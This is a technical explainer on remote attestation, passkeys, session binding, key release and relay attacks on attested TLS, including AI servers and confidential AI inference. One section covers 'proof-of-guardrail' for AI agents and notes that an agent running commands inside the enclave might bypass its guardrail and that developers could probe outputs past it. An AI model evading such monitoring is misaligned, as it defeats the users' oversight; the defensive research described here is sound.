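Large AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate from the processor that signs a TDX or SEV-SNP report. RFC 9334 calls a machine with several separately attested parts a composite device. Its example is a large router in which every slot produces evidence about itself. One main slot, the lead attester, collects the evidence, adds a description of the router's layout and sends everything to the verifier.

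An AI server can use the same arrangement. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100, can sign a report about their firmware with a key that NVIDIA certified. The confidential virtual machine acts as the lead attester. It sends the GPU a nonce, collects the signed report, and checks it or forwards it to the verifier with the processor's report. The verifier then has one certificate chain that ends at Intel or AMD and another that ends at NVIDIA.

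Valid reports from the processor and the GPU do not show that the GPU is connected to that virtual machine. Software inside the virtual machine has to make the connection by setting up an encrypted session with the GPU that signed the report. It can also put a hash of the GPU's report in the free data field of the processor's report. The verifier can rely on this only if the processor's report shows that the virtual machine loaded software that performs these steps. A flaw in that software could undermine the GPU's evidence even if both chips worked correctly.

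### What a valid report leaves open

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) gives the relying party three checks. The signature must trace back to the processor's manufacturer, the measurement must match a list the relying party trusts, and the nonce must be fresh. If all three succeed, and nobody has stolen the attestation key, a genuine TEE started with the approved code.

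The attested code may still have bugs. Its hash identifies the exact program, including any flaws. When a researcher discovers a flaw, the hash stays the same, so the reference value provider has to remove that hash from its list, or the verifier will keep accepting the vulnerable program.

The verifier also learns little from the report about what happened in memory after the code loaded. Suppose a server starts on Monday with approved software, and on Tuesday an attacker exploits a bug to run malicious code in its memory. When the verifier sends a new nonce on Wednesday, the hardware produces a new signature over the nonce and Monday's measurements, so the server passes. Software can extend Intel's registers with new measurements while it runs, but an attacker who hijacks a program in memory has no reason to record the attack. Wisehart leaves attacks after start-up to separate monitoring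 software. Attestation can at least confirm that this software was present at start-up.

Neither company's report gives the machine's location. AMD's CHIP_ID identifies the processor, which helps a relying party that keeps its own list of where it installed each one. RFC 9334 similarly says that a company that wants to admit only its own laptops needs a record of them, because evidence that a laptop is healthy and from a certain manufacturer isn't enough. Location matters because someone who physically holds a machine can attack it in ways that a remote intruder cannot.

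An attestation report doesn't identify the machine's operator either. An AMD report can include a hash of the key a customer used to approve the virtual machine's contents, but this identifies the customer, not the company that runs the server. Another field, HOST_DATA, holds whatever the hypervisor supplied at launch. An operator could put its name there, but the processor would sign the name without checking it.

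### Giving a hash a meaning

A measurement is a 48-byte string that an outsider cannot interpret until someone connects it to a program. Most simply, the program's maker can publish a list of approved hashes. A match shows that the server runs a program the maker approved, but the outsider must trust the maker's account of what the program does.

Publishing the source code helps only if outsiders can reproduce the hash from it. Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different files, because the tools may insert details such as the date or a folder name. Even one different byte changes the hash. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who uses the same source code and tools gets an identical file. Independent researchers can then read the code, build it and check that its hash matches the one the server reports.

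A company could still treat one customer differently by publishing a harmless program for researchers to inspect while also approving a second version that copies that customer's data. A public log makes this harder to hide. The company adds the hash of every approved version to a list from which it cannot delete entries, and customers' software refuses to connect to any server whose hash is not on the list. The company could still add the harmful version, but anyone could see the extra hash and ask for its source code.

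Some code has to stay secret. Bicakci considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. If applicants could read the scoring rules, they could tailor their applications to the model. The agency can include the rules in the measurement without publishing them, but then applicants cannot compute the hash themselves. They need an auditor who has seen the approved rules to confirm that the hash matches those rules. Bicakci adds that even a successful check does not show that the model made a good decision.

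### Proof that a guardrail ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested how much users of an AI agent can learn from attestation. A developer may advertise that an agent has a guardrail, which is software that checks its messages and actions, but users cannot see whether the guardrail is switched on. The developer may want to keep the agent private because its instructions are a trade secret.

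In their design, a public wrapper program f contains the guardrail. An enclave loads f and records its measurement m, and only then does the developer load the private agent. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail. When a user sends a message x and the agent produces a response r, the wrapper computes

d = Hash(x, r)

and the enclave signs a document that contains m and d. The user computes m from the public source code and d from the conversation, then checks that both match the signed document. The agent stays secret, but the user knows which guardrail handled the response.

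The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the agent's response in another 100, and the checks detected every change. Running inside the enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. With one set of test questions, the average response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Signing added about a tenth of a second, and the user's check took five milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the same agent, mainly because the enclave must keep its whole operating system and all its software in memory.

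Users of this system trust Amazon both to run the server and to certify the report about it, so they lack the separation between chipmaker and cloud operator that Intel's or AMD's reports can offer. The agent also used GPT-5.1, and one of the two guardrails used the safety model Llama Guard 3, both through services outside the enclave. The proof covers the code that called those services, but users have to decide whether to trust the answers. In the version for the messaging app Telegram, the signed data includes the response but not the user's question, so the proof shows that the response passed through the guardrail but not which question it answered.

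A guardrail can also run correctly and still miss unsafe or false content. In the tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. The other guardrail, a fact-checking tool called Loki, caught 81% of false statements. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise a proof-of-guardrail as a proof of safety.

Users need the guardrail's source code to interpret the hash, but a dishonest developer can use the same code to test harmful responses until some get past the guardrail. The enclave does not measure the private agent, so an agent that can run commands inside the enclave might find a way around the guardrail. The researchers suggest letting developers load only written instructions, not executable code, to limit what an agent could do. They also want users to accept proofs only for guardrails that researchers have tested and recommended,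 because most users will not examine the code themselves.

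## How is a permission tied to one device?

A website ties a permission to a device by storing the device's public key with a user's account. At each sign-in, the site requires a new signature from the matching private key. Browsers do this through WebAuthn, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), and most people know the resulting keys as passkeys. A passkey protects only the sign-in. Other techniques protect the session that follows, or release secrets only to approved servers.

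### What a passkey signs

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) uses the word "authenticator" for whatever holds the private key, which may be a security key, a phone's enclave, a TPM or a password manager. Registration works as follows:

1. The website sends the browser a random challenge, the site's domain name and the user's account name.
2. The browser writes a short record, the client data, containing the challenge and the address of the page that asked. It sends the authenticator the domain name and a hash of this record.
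3. The user touches the authenticator and, if the site requires it, enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint. The authenticator creates a key pair that it will use only for that domain.
4. The authenticator returns the public key, an ID for the key and some facts about itself, the authenticator data. It can add an attestation signature.
5. The website checks the challenge, address and domain, then stores the public key with the account.

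The website should also refuse a key ID that it has already registered. Otherwise an attacker who learned a victim's key ID and public key could attach them to the attacker's own account. The victim might then sign in to that account by mistake and save private data there.

At sign-in, the website sends a new challenge, the browser writes new client data, and the user touches the authenticator again. The authenticator computes

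signature = Sign(d, A ‖ H(C))

where d is the private key, A is the authenticator data, C is the client data and H is the SHA-256 hash. A is usually 37 bytes long at this stage: a 32-byte hash of the domain name, one byte of flags and a 4-byte counter. With the 32-byte hash of C, the authenticator signs 69 bytes.

The flags add up to a single number. User presence adds 1 and user verification adds 4. The authenticator adds 8 if the owner can copy the key to other devices and 16 if a backup exists. A touch and a PIN on a security key that never exports its keys give 5, while a face check on a phone with a synced, backed-up passkey gives 29. A touch alone gives 1, and changing that to 5 afterwards invalidates the signature.

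The challenge prevents replay because an old signature covers an old challenge. A phishing site could get a genuine challenge from the bank and pass it to a victim's browser, but the browser would not let the site use the bank's key, and the authenticator has no key for the site's own domain. Even if the authenticator signed, the client data would contain the phishing site's address, so the bank would reject the signature. This protection depends on an uncompromised browser. The authenticator receives only a hash of the client data, so it can't check the address, and malware that controls the browser can insert any address.

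The signature counter is a weak check for copied keys. It normally rises with every signature, so if a website last received 40 and now receives 38, there may be two copies of the key. W3C treats this as a sign of copying but not proof, because a faulty device or messages arriving out of order can have the same effect. Some authenticators leave the counter at zero.

All of this depends on the server doing its checks. Notebookcheck describes a flaw, fixed in July 2026, in which Windows 11 wrote sign-in signatures to a log that ordinary accounts could read. Microsoft's Entra ID did not properly prevent reuse of those signatures, so a person who read the log could have taken over a privileged cloud account even though the private keys never left their authenticators.

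### Security keys against real phishing

In July 2022 phishers attacked Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had given every employee a security key. At least 76 employees received text messages in under a minute, linking to a copy of the company's sign-in page on a domain the attackers had registered less than 40 minutes earlier (Cloudflare, 2022). Three employees entered their passwords.

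The fake page forwarded each password to the attackers immediately and then asked for a one-time code. At many companies the employee would have typed in the code, and the attackers would have used it before it expired. Cloudflare requires a security key instead of a code, so the attackers could not sign in when they tried the stolen passwords on the real page.

This is good evidence that the keys stopped those break-ins, because the attackers had correct passwords and tried them. But it is one campaign, described by a company that sells related security products. The fake page was designed to collect codes, so the incident is little evidence of how well keys work against attackers who prepare for them. The page would also have offered remote-control software to anyone who got past the code request. No employee reached that step, and Cloudflare says its other defences would have blocked the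 software, but a security key alone doesn't protect a computer that an attacker controls. Cloudflare also says that, like Google, it has seen no successful phishing since it introduced the keys.

Cloudflare required a key for every application, so the attackers had no weaker sign-in method to exploit. The Hacker News, in an article promoting the sign-in company Beyond Identity, describes an attack that Proofpoint researchers demonstrated against Entra ID. A phishing site sits between the victim and the real sign-in page and pretends to be a browser that doesn't support passkeys. Entra ID then offers another method, such as a text-message code, so the victim signs in without the passkey's protection against fake addresses. The phishing site captures both the code and the session cookie.

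### Device-bound and synced passkeys

A device-bound passkey stays in the hardware that created it, so an owner who loses the device needs a second registered device or another way to recover the account. Services such as iCloud Keychain and 1Password avoid this problem by copying a synced passkey to all the owner's devices. Synced passkeys resist phishing just as well, because they sign the same client data. In 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced in *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* that it would recommend passkeys wherever a service supports them.

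A synced passkey ties a permission to a cloud account rather than a device. An attacker who takes over that account, or abuses its recovery process, may be able to load the passkey onto a new phone. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* warns that some services also let people share passkeys with each other, and that a public website often can't tell which devices hold a copy. It adds that people can share passwords and one-time codes too.

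NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) reflects this difference in its three assurance levels, which US federal agencies use to decide how strong a sign-in must be.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors, such as a device and a PIN | One | Two | Two |
| Protection against phishing | Optional | The service must offer it | Required |
| Synced passkeys | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
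| Longest session before signing in again | 30 days | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Longest idle time | No set limit | 1 hour | 15 minutes |

NIST requires only the 12-hour time limit and recommends the others. Level 3 also requires a non-exportable private key held in an isolated, hardware-protected environment. Every sign-in must resist replay and show the user's intent, for example through a touch. The authenticator must be validated under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, though the standard's lowest level is enough. NIST recommends resistance to side-channel attacks but doesn't require it.

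NIST says that Level 3 gives "very high confidence" that the person signing in controls the authenticator registered to the account. Level 3 isn't designed to stop an owner from deliberately lending the authenticator to someone else.

### Registration without attestation

The flags indicate whether a passkey is device-bound, and a model number in the registration data identifies which authenticator model created the key. Without attestation, a website cannot verify either. In 2026 the security researcher Scott Helme demonstrated that, without attestation, a website also cannot tell whether an authenticator was involved at all.

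Helme built a page containing malicious JavaScript of the kind an attacker might insert through a bug or a compromised analytics service. The script requests a registration challenge, creates a key pair in the browser's ordinary memory and writes the registration response itself. The site accepts the key, and the user sees no prompt. In Helme's second demonstration, the script waits until the user registers a real passkey and replaces its public key with the attacker's on the way to the website. The site then accepts the attacker's passkey, and the one displayed in the user's password manager will never work.

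Later signature checks cannot reveal the fraud, because the attacker's key produces valid signatures for the public key on file. Helme recommends asking for a password or another proof of identity before adding a passkey, and notifying the user of each new one. Attestation would have exposed a key made in JavaScript, but it would not stop an attacker from trying to register a genuine security key of their own.

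Helme does not require attestation at Report URI, the website-monitoring service he works on. Requiring it would shut out the passkeys that most of the service's users have. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, publishes the certificates that websites need to check attestations. Its list includes Yubico and Thales but not 1Password, iCloud Keychain or Google Password Manager, because a passkey that moves between devices is not tied to a single piece of hardware that an attestation could identify.

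NIST agrees for public websites, arguing that people whose passkeys are refused may go back to methods that are vulnerable to phishing. It recommends attestation for government staff and contractors, who can be given approved hardware. Austria is stricter with the general public. According to the programmer Armin Ronacher, anyone using a passkey with the country's electronic identity system, which covers taxes and medical records, has to buy a hardware token from an approved list.

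### Tying the session to a key

After a passkey sign-in, the website usually sends the browser an ordinary cookie. Helme (2026) points out in *Device Bound Session Credentials* that a thief who copies the cookie can enter the account without the passkey. The session therefore needs its own proof that the visitor holds a key.

**Mutual TLS** adds this proof to the encrypted connection. Normally only the server presents a certificate when a connection begins, but with mutual TLS the client also presents one and signs part of the opening exchange. The service can put a hash of the client's certificate into an access token and accept the token only over connections that use that certificate. Somebody has to issue and renew a certificate for every client, so this method suits servers and company laptops.

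**DPoP**, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, works without client certificates. A program creates a key pair, and the service that issues its access token puts a hash of the public key in the token. With each request, the program sends a statement signed with the private key, containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. A thief who has only the token can't sign these statements. The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so it can't prove the amount in a payment request.

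Neither standard requires the key to be in hardware. If a program keeps its key in an ordinary file, malware can copy the key together with the token.

**Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)**, the Chrome feature described earlier, does use hardware. After sign-in, the browser creates a key in the device's hardware at the website's request, and uses it only to replace each short-lived cookie when it expires. If each cookie lasts ten minutes and malware copies one after three, the thief has seven minutes of access.

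Each session has its own key, so websites can't use the keys to track people across the web. To prevent such tracking, Chrome also sends no attestation, as Ackerman and colleagues explain, so the website has to trust that the key is in hardware. DBSC doesn't stop an attacker from starting a session on their own machine. If a phishing site signs in with a stolen password and code, DBSC binds the new session to the attacker's machine. A passkey prevents that kind of theft, while DBSC limits the theft of cookies from a session that began properly.

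By late 2026, DBSC was in production use but far from universal. Helme reports that Chrome began a gradual release on Windows with version 145 and on macOS with version 147, and that his own Mac was in a control group without the feature. A browser that doesn't support DBSC ignores the website's invitation to use it and keeps using ordinary cookies. The specification is still a draft, and *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core* (Balliauw, 2026) describes Microsoft's server support in .NET 11 as experimental.

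Report URI has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September, less than four months after its first code went live. Three weeks later, 67.7% of its active sessions had a bound key (Helme, 2026, *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*). Because everyone received the offer, this figure mainly measures how many users had a browser that supports DBSC. Most Report URI users are developers and security professionals, so the share is probably lower elsewhere.

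Vercel, a website hosting platform, began a slower rollout in November. Its technology chief, Malte Ubl, said that connected apps created many special cases (Zorz, 2026, *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*). Vercel is also adding DPoP to its command-line tool and building a substitute for browsers without DBSC, though Ubl admits the substitute is less secure.

Evidence about actual theft is weaker. Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions at Google, but give no number and don't say how they measured it. If Google published the results from its control groups, they could provide a proper comparison.

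### Approving a single action

A bound session shows that requests come from the same device, but not that the user approved any particular request. WebAuthn can show this approval because the website chooses the challenge. W3C describes a sign-in signature as evidence that the user consented to "a specific transaction", such as completing a purchase. *Credentials API data*, documentation from the digital wallet provider Dfns, lists "action signing" alongside login as a use of the same client data.

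Suppose a purchasing program needs a manager's approval to pay supplier number 7. The server writes an order with the supplier number, a limit of €50 and an expiry time of 15:00, then hashes these three values with the random number 41 to make the challenge. In this toy version of the hash, the server starts from 0, adds each value in turn, squares the result and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

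| Value in the order | Result for the approved order | Result if the limit is €90 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier 7 | 7² = 49, leaving 49 | 7² = 49, leaving 49 |
| Limit of €50 or €90 | 99² = 9801, leaving 4 | 139² = 19321, leaving 18 |
| Expiry at 15:00 | 19² = 361, leaving 70 | 33² = 1089, leaving 22 |
| Random number 41 | 111² = 12321, leaving 2 | 63² = 3969, leaving 89 |

The challenge is 2, and the approval then works like a sign-in:

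1. The browser shows the manager the order and puts the challenge into the client data.
2. The manager enters a PIN and touches the security key, which signs the authenticator data and the hash of the client data.
3. The server hashes its stored order again, gets 2, and checks that the signed client data contains 2. It also checks the signature and the user verification flag.
4. If the time is before 15:00 and nobody has used this approval before, the server makes the payment and marks the order as used.

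Someone who copies the approval can't use it for a €90 payment, because that order needs a signature over 89. The random number makes two otherwise identical orders different, so last week's approval can't authorize this week's purchase. The server can keep the order, client data, authenticator data and signature for an auditor to check later against the manager's public key.

The hash includes the expiry time and the limit, but the server has to enforce them, because a security key would sign an expired order. The manager also has to trust the screen. The security key receives only a hash, so malware could show an order for €50 while requesting a signature for one of €90. Showing the order on a separate phone would force the attacker to compromise two devices.

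### Releasing a secret to an approved server

A server can't touch a security key as a person can, so its permissions depend on attestation. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, by Confidential AI, a company that sells such systems, considers a developer who licenses an AI model to a customer. The customer wants to run the model on its own servers, but the developer doesn't want the customer to copy the weights.

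1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the encrypted file.
2. The developer gives the decryption key to a key broker, a program in a confidential virtual machine, along with a rule about which software may receive it.
3. The customer's server, also a confidential virtual machine, sends the broker an attestation report.
4. If the report satisfies the rule, the broker sends the key, encrypted so that only the reported machine can read it.
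5. The server decrypts the weights in protected memory, where the approved program uses them.

Confidential AI found that an ordinary launch measurement was not specific enough. Its servers run Kubernetes, which starts and stops many packaged programs, or containers, on each virtual machine. The measurement covers the virtual machine's system software but not the containers, because nobody knows at launch which ones will run. Two containers on one machine would therefore present the same report, and either could collect the other's secrets. The company had to give each workload its own identity, so that a different program, or the same program with different start-up options, would get no key. It could not take this identity from Kubernetes' control software, because that software runs outside the protected machine and the customer could alter it.

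The broker can't take a key back. If the developer withdraws approval of a program, a server already running it still has the key and the decrypted weights.

### Sealing data to a measured state

Sealing lets a machine make a similar decision without a remote broker. A TPM encrypts a secret together with a rule about its start-up registers, and decrypts it only when the registers satisfy the rule. In the earlier toy example, a normal start left the register at 73, while an altered bootloader left it at 33. If the owner seals a disk encryption key to the value 73, the altered machine can still read the encrypted data on the disk, but its TPM will not release the key needed to decrypt it. Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption can work this way.

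A legitimate update to the bootloader also changes the register, and the TPM can't distinguish an update from an attack. BitLocker therefore gives owners a recovery key, and administrators can suspend protection before a planned update. Another option is to seal the secret to a signing authority's public key, so that the TPM accepts any register value the authority has signed. This makes updates easier, but whoever controls the authority's private key can also approve harmful software.

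On a device with DICE, software can get a similar effect by encrypting its data with a key computed from its layer's secret, which altered software would not receive.

Sealing doesn't ensure that a file is the latest version. Someone who controls the disk can replace today's sealed file with last month's, and the TPM will open it as long as the start-up registers match. To detect this, software can store a version number in the file and compare it with a counter in the TPM that only goes up.

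### Requiring several people

An organisation may not want any single person or machine to use its most important keys alone. An HSM can require approval from a quorum, such as three of five named officers, before it changes an access rule, restores a backup or uses a particular key. Each officer approves with a separate smartcard or key. An attacker then has to compromise or persuade three officers, and the organisation can still act when two are unavailable.

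For backups, an organisation can split the key itself, usually by secret sharing, which hides the key as a point on a line or curve. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three officers should be able to restore it. The HSM picks a random number, say 5, and computes 7 + 5x modulo 19 for x = 1, 2 and 3. The officers receive 12, 17 and 3. The first and third officers can together calculate the slope of the line as (3 − 12) / 2, which is 5 modulo 19. Subtracting the slope from the first share gives the key, 12 − 5 = 7. An officer with only one share learns nothing about the key, because every possible key lies on some line through that point.

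Combining the shares puts the whole key in one place, so the officers should do it inside an HSM and not on a laptop. Quorums suit rare decisions better than routine ones, because a service that signs thousands of tokens a second can't wait for three people to approve each token. The officers can instead control who may change the service or replace its key.

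## Can evidence from one machine be passed off as another's?

Evidence from one machine can be passed off as another's if nothing ties it to the connection that carries it. In a relay attack, an attacker forwards the verifier's request to an uncompromised machine and passes the response back. The evidence has a valid signature, the correct nonce and genuine measurements, but it describes a different machine from the one that receives the verifier's data.

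### The cuckoo attack

Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* set out the problem for TPMs in 2008. Alice wants to know whether a PC is safe before she types a password, so she connects a trusted phone, which sends the PC's TPM a nonce and checks the quote. Malware on the PC forwards the nonce to the attacker's own computer, which has a genuine TPM and runs clean software. The quote comes back with a valid certificate and the expected register values, so the phone approves the PC, and the malware records the password. Parno named this the cuckoo attack.

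The attack works because the TPM's endorsement certificate shows that a key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not which computer contains that TPM. Parno modeled the situation in predicate logic and derived the contradiction that Alice's PC is both trusted and untrusted. The faulty assumption was that a computer's own report is enough to establish which TPM it contains.

Unplugging the network doesn't help, because the attacker, who physically holds the other TPM, could extract its private key and give it to the malware in advance. Alice has to learn her TPM's public key from a source that the malware doesn't control. Parno considered a barcode on the computer's case with a hash of the key, and a port wired directly to the TPM, but found no fully satisfactory answer for the computers of the time.

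The problem persists in newer designs. *PRA-TLS* (2026) considers an enclave that checks the program connecting to it. The enclave can't reach the machine's attestation service directly, so its request travels through the program it is checking. A malicious program can send the request to a clean machine instead.

### Attaching evidence to a connection

TLS is the protocol that encrypts connections between browsers and websites. Attested TLS adds remote attestation, which lets a client check the server's software before sending private data, such as a question for an AI model.

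A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on a secret without sending it. In a toy version, both use the numbers 5 and 23. The client picks a secret 4 and sends the remainder of 5⁴ after dividing by 23, which is 4. The server picks a secret 3 and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. The client then computes 10⁴ = 10,000, the server computes 4³ = 64, and both get a remainder of 18, which is their shared secret. With numbers of realistic size, an eavesdropper who sees the two remainders that were sent can't compute the shared secret. The server also signs a record of the exchange, which shows the client that the 10 came from the holder of a particular signing key.

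Sardar and Jones (2026), in *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, compare three points at which the server can send its evidence:

- **Before the handshake.** The server prepares the evidence in advance and puts it in its certificate. The client has not yet sent a nonce, so an attacker can replay old evidence.
- **During the handshake.** The client sends a nonce in its first message, and the server returns fresh evidence with its certificate. This takes no extra round trip.
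- **After the handshake.** The two sides set up an ordinary TLS connection and exchange evidence inside it. This takes longer, and the client has to hold back private data until it has checked the evidence.

In a 2024 conference abstract, Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, recommended the middle option for combining high security with low delay. He later found serious faults in it.

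*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) showed that an attacker can divert a client to a different server when attestation evidence replaces the server's ordinary certificate. The measurement doesn't include the server's internet name, so every machine running the same software looks equally acceptable to the client. The client still reaches the right program, but it may be running in a data centre where the attacker can tamper with the hardware.

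### Seven bindings that failed

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, presented at the ESORICS security conference, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) asked whether a server could prevent relays by putting the right data in the report's free data field. They tested four values and three combinations of them. The values were the random number that every TLS client sends, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, and an "early exporter", which is computed from the client's opening message.

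*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) tests seven bindings with ProVerif, a program that treats the cryptography as unbreakable and searches for ways to misuse the messages. The test requires that if a client accepts evidence in a session with secret x, and the server produced that evidence in a session with secret y, then x equals y. This property has three levels, for the secret from the key exchange, the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, and the keys that encrypt the client's data. The paper reports that all seven bindings failed even the first level.

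Much of the difficulty arises because the server produces its evidence before the keys for the client's data exist and before the client has authenticated the server.

In October 2025 the researchers reported the flaw to Cocos AI, an open-source system for running AI on confidential virtual machines. In March 2026 the flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and the identifier *CVE-2026-33697*, which covers Cocos versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. The researchers also named three other systems: Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's Private Processing. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that Private Processing lets WhatsApp users apply AI to their messages inside enclaves that Meta is not supposed to be able to read. Trail of Bits had audited Private Processing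 without using formal methods and had not found the relay attack.

### How much depends on a leaked key?

The seven failures involved two quite different attacks. One works when the evidence contains only the client's random number. The attacker passes that number to a genuine enclave, collects the evidence and presents it over a connection that uses the attacker's own key. This attack doesn't require any secret to leak. The researchers originally classed Meta's design as vulnerable to it.

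Three of the seven bindings include the server's public key, so an attacker also needs the matching private key to defeat them. Suppose the attacker has it. The client sends its 4 as before. The attacker picks 2 as its secret number, sends 2, the remainder when 5² = 25 is divided by 23, and signs the exchange with the stolen key. The client and the attacker now share the secret 16. In a second connection, the attacker forwards the client's nonce to the real enclave and gets fresh evidence covering that nonce and the enclave's public key. All the client's checks pass. The attacker reads the client's question, passes it to the enclave and returns the real answer, so the client notices nothing.

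Sources disagree about how likely such a leak is. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, a page from a threat-monitoring service, says an attacker would need physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. Sakurai, a researcher at the Japanese company Acompany, takes a similar view in *TEE Anchor* (2026), but doesn't count bugs in the program inside the enclave. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues argue in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) that physical access is unnecessary. A flaw in the program could expose the key, or someone could load the key from outside the enclave. The key could also be guessable, since a fault in some AMD Zen 5 processors let them return poor random numbers while reporting success. The researchers don't claim that this fault exposed any particular attested TLS system.

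A malicious host may also be able to read the key from memory. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that does this. The same attack lets the host read customers' data directly or forge reports, so an attacker who can use it has little need for a relay.

A relay helps an attacker most when a stolen key stays usable for a long time. Cocos creates a new key for every connection, so a thief has to extract it during the handshake. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses other designs that attest the server's long-lived certificate key. Anyone who steals that key can impersonate the server on ordinary equipment for as long as suitable evidence is available. The case against nonce-only bindings is therefore strong, and their flaw is much more serious with a long-lived key than with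 a fresh key for each connection, where only a second line of defence is missing.

### Replies and repairs

Cocos accepted the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina write that the protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the enclave, but that a design shouldn't rely entirely on one assumption. They planned to bind the evidence more tightly to the handshake and to investigate sending it after the handshake instead.

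In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) replied for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, that the flaw is in a protocol and leaves the hardware and remote attestation intact. He recommends releasing a shared secret only to attested enclaves, as a key broker does, and using it to set up the connection. A machine that never received the secret can't join the connection. But the secret still has to reach the right enclave, and anyone who later steals it can impersonate that enclave, so this method also depends on a key staying inside the hardware.

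Several projects have withdrawn or changed their designs. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its prototype in July 2026, and the matching IETF draft was withdrawn the next day. In September, Privasys, which makes software for enclaves, changed two of its libraries so that evidence comes after the handshake. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) lists versions before 0.5.0 of another Privasys library as vulnerable.

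It is less clear whether Contrast and Meta are still vulnerable. Sardar and his co-authors still call both vulnerable in their September draft, but OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), published later that month, implies that version 1.16.0 contains a fix. The draft also moves Meta's updated design to the group that combines a nonce with the server's public key, so the attack on it would now need a leaked key. Meta revised its technical white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), again on 20 October, and the September draft doesn't cover that revision.

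The draft compares the score of 7.5 with scores for attacks on the processors themselves, such as 5.9 for Fabricked and 5.3 for BadRAM, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores support this conclusion only weakly. TEE.fail, a physical attack that can extract attestation keys, has no score because chipmakers exclude such attacks from what they promise to prevent. The draft's list of 14 published entries also counts the original Cocos flaw three times, under identifiers from three databases. Some of the highest scores are for programming errors, including one that made Cocos accept AMD reports with an empty free data field.

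### Evidence tied to the session's secret

The researchers recommend sending evidence after the handshake. TLS can export a value that both ends compute from the session's secrets and never send over the network. The exchange then works as follows:

1. The client and server complete an ordinary handshake, and the server identifies itself with an ordinary certificate.
2. The client sends a nonce over the encrypted connection.
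3. The enclave exports a value from the session and requests a report that covers this value and the nonce.
4. The client exports the value at its own end and sends private data only if the two match.

In the toy attack, the client shares the secret 16 with the attacker, whose separate connection to the enclave has a different secret, say 19. The enclave's evidence therefore covers a value derived from 19, which doesn't match the one the client expects, derived from 16. If the attacker forwards the original 4 and 10 unchanged, the client and the enclave both get 18 and the evidence matches, but the attacker doesn't know the 18, so it can't read the traffic. A stolen signing key is therefore no longer enough for the attack to succeed, but the method still fails if the attacker can forge reports or read the session's secrets in the enclave's memory.

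The protocol is hard to deploy on the web. Sardar and Jones point out that browsers don't let web pages export these values. Many websites also route their traffic through a company such as Cloudflare, which ends the visitor's TLS connection and opens another to the server, so the visitor and the server have different secrets. Sardar and Jones consider their code best suited to links between servers when one owner controls both ends.

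Gu and colleagues propose another method, TLSLatch, which attests the number the server sends in the key exchange. The real enclave would attest its 10, so a client that had received the attacker's 2 would refuse to continue. A small program on the client holds back outgoing data until this check succeeds, so existing applications need no changes. In tests, small requests took 57% to 66% less time than with a gateway that wraps one encrypted connection inside another. Sardar and colleagues argue that a binding must include a shared secret, whereas TLSLatch relies on the enclave to keep its half of the exchange private.

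### Measuring distance with a clock

Even a well-bound connection can lead to a machine in the wrong place. A time limit can rule out distant machines, because no signal travels faster than light. If a machine answers an unpredictable challenge within time t, its distance d satisfies

d ≤ c·t/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and the 2 accounts for the return journey. A reply within one millisecond puts the machine at most 150 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, but the verifier can't count on this because an attacker might use a radio link.

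Relaying a message can only add delay, so a distant machine can't appear to be nearby. A slow reply doesn't prove that a machine is distant, because a busy network can also delay replies from a nearby one.

The reply time includes any calculation the machine does. Parno found that TPMs took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the Earth about four times. Sakurai cites more recent measurements of about 550 milliseconds for a hardware TPM and 300 for a virtual one, which would still allow a machine anywhere on Earth to pass. Distance-bounding protocols therefore keep the signature out of the timed part:

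1. The chip picks 20 secret random bits and sends a hash that commits it to them.
2. The verifier sends one random bit. The chip returns it unchanged if its first secret bit is 0 and flipped if it is 1, and the verifier times the reply. They repeat this for all 20 bits.
3. The chip reveals its secret bits and signs the whole exchange.

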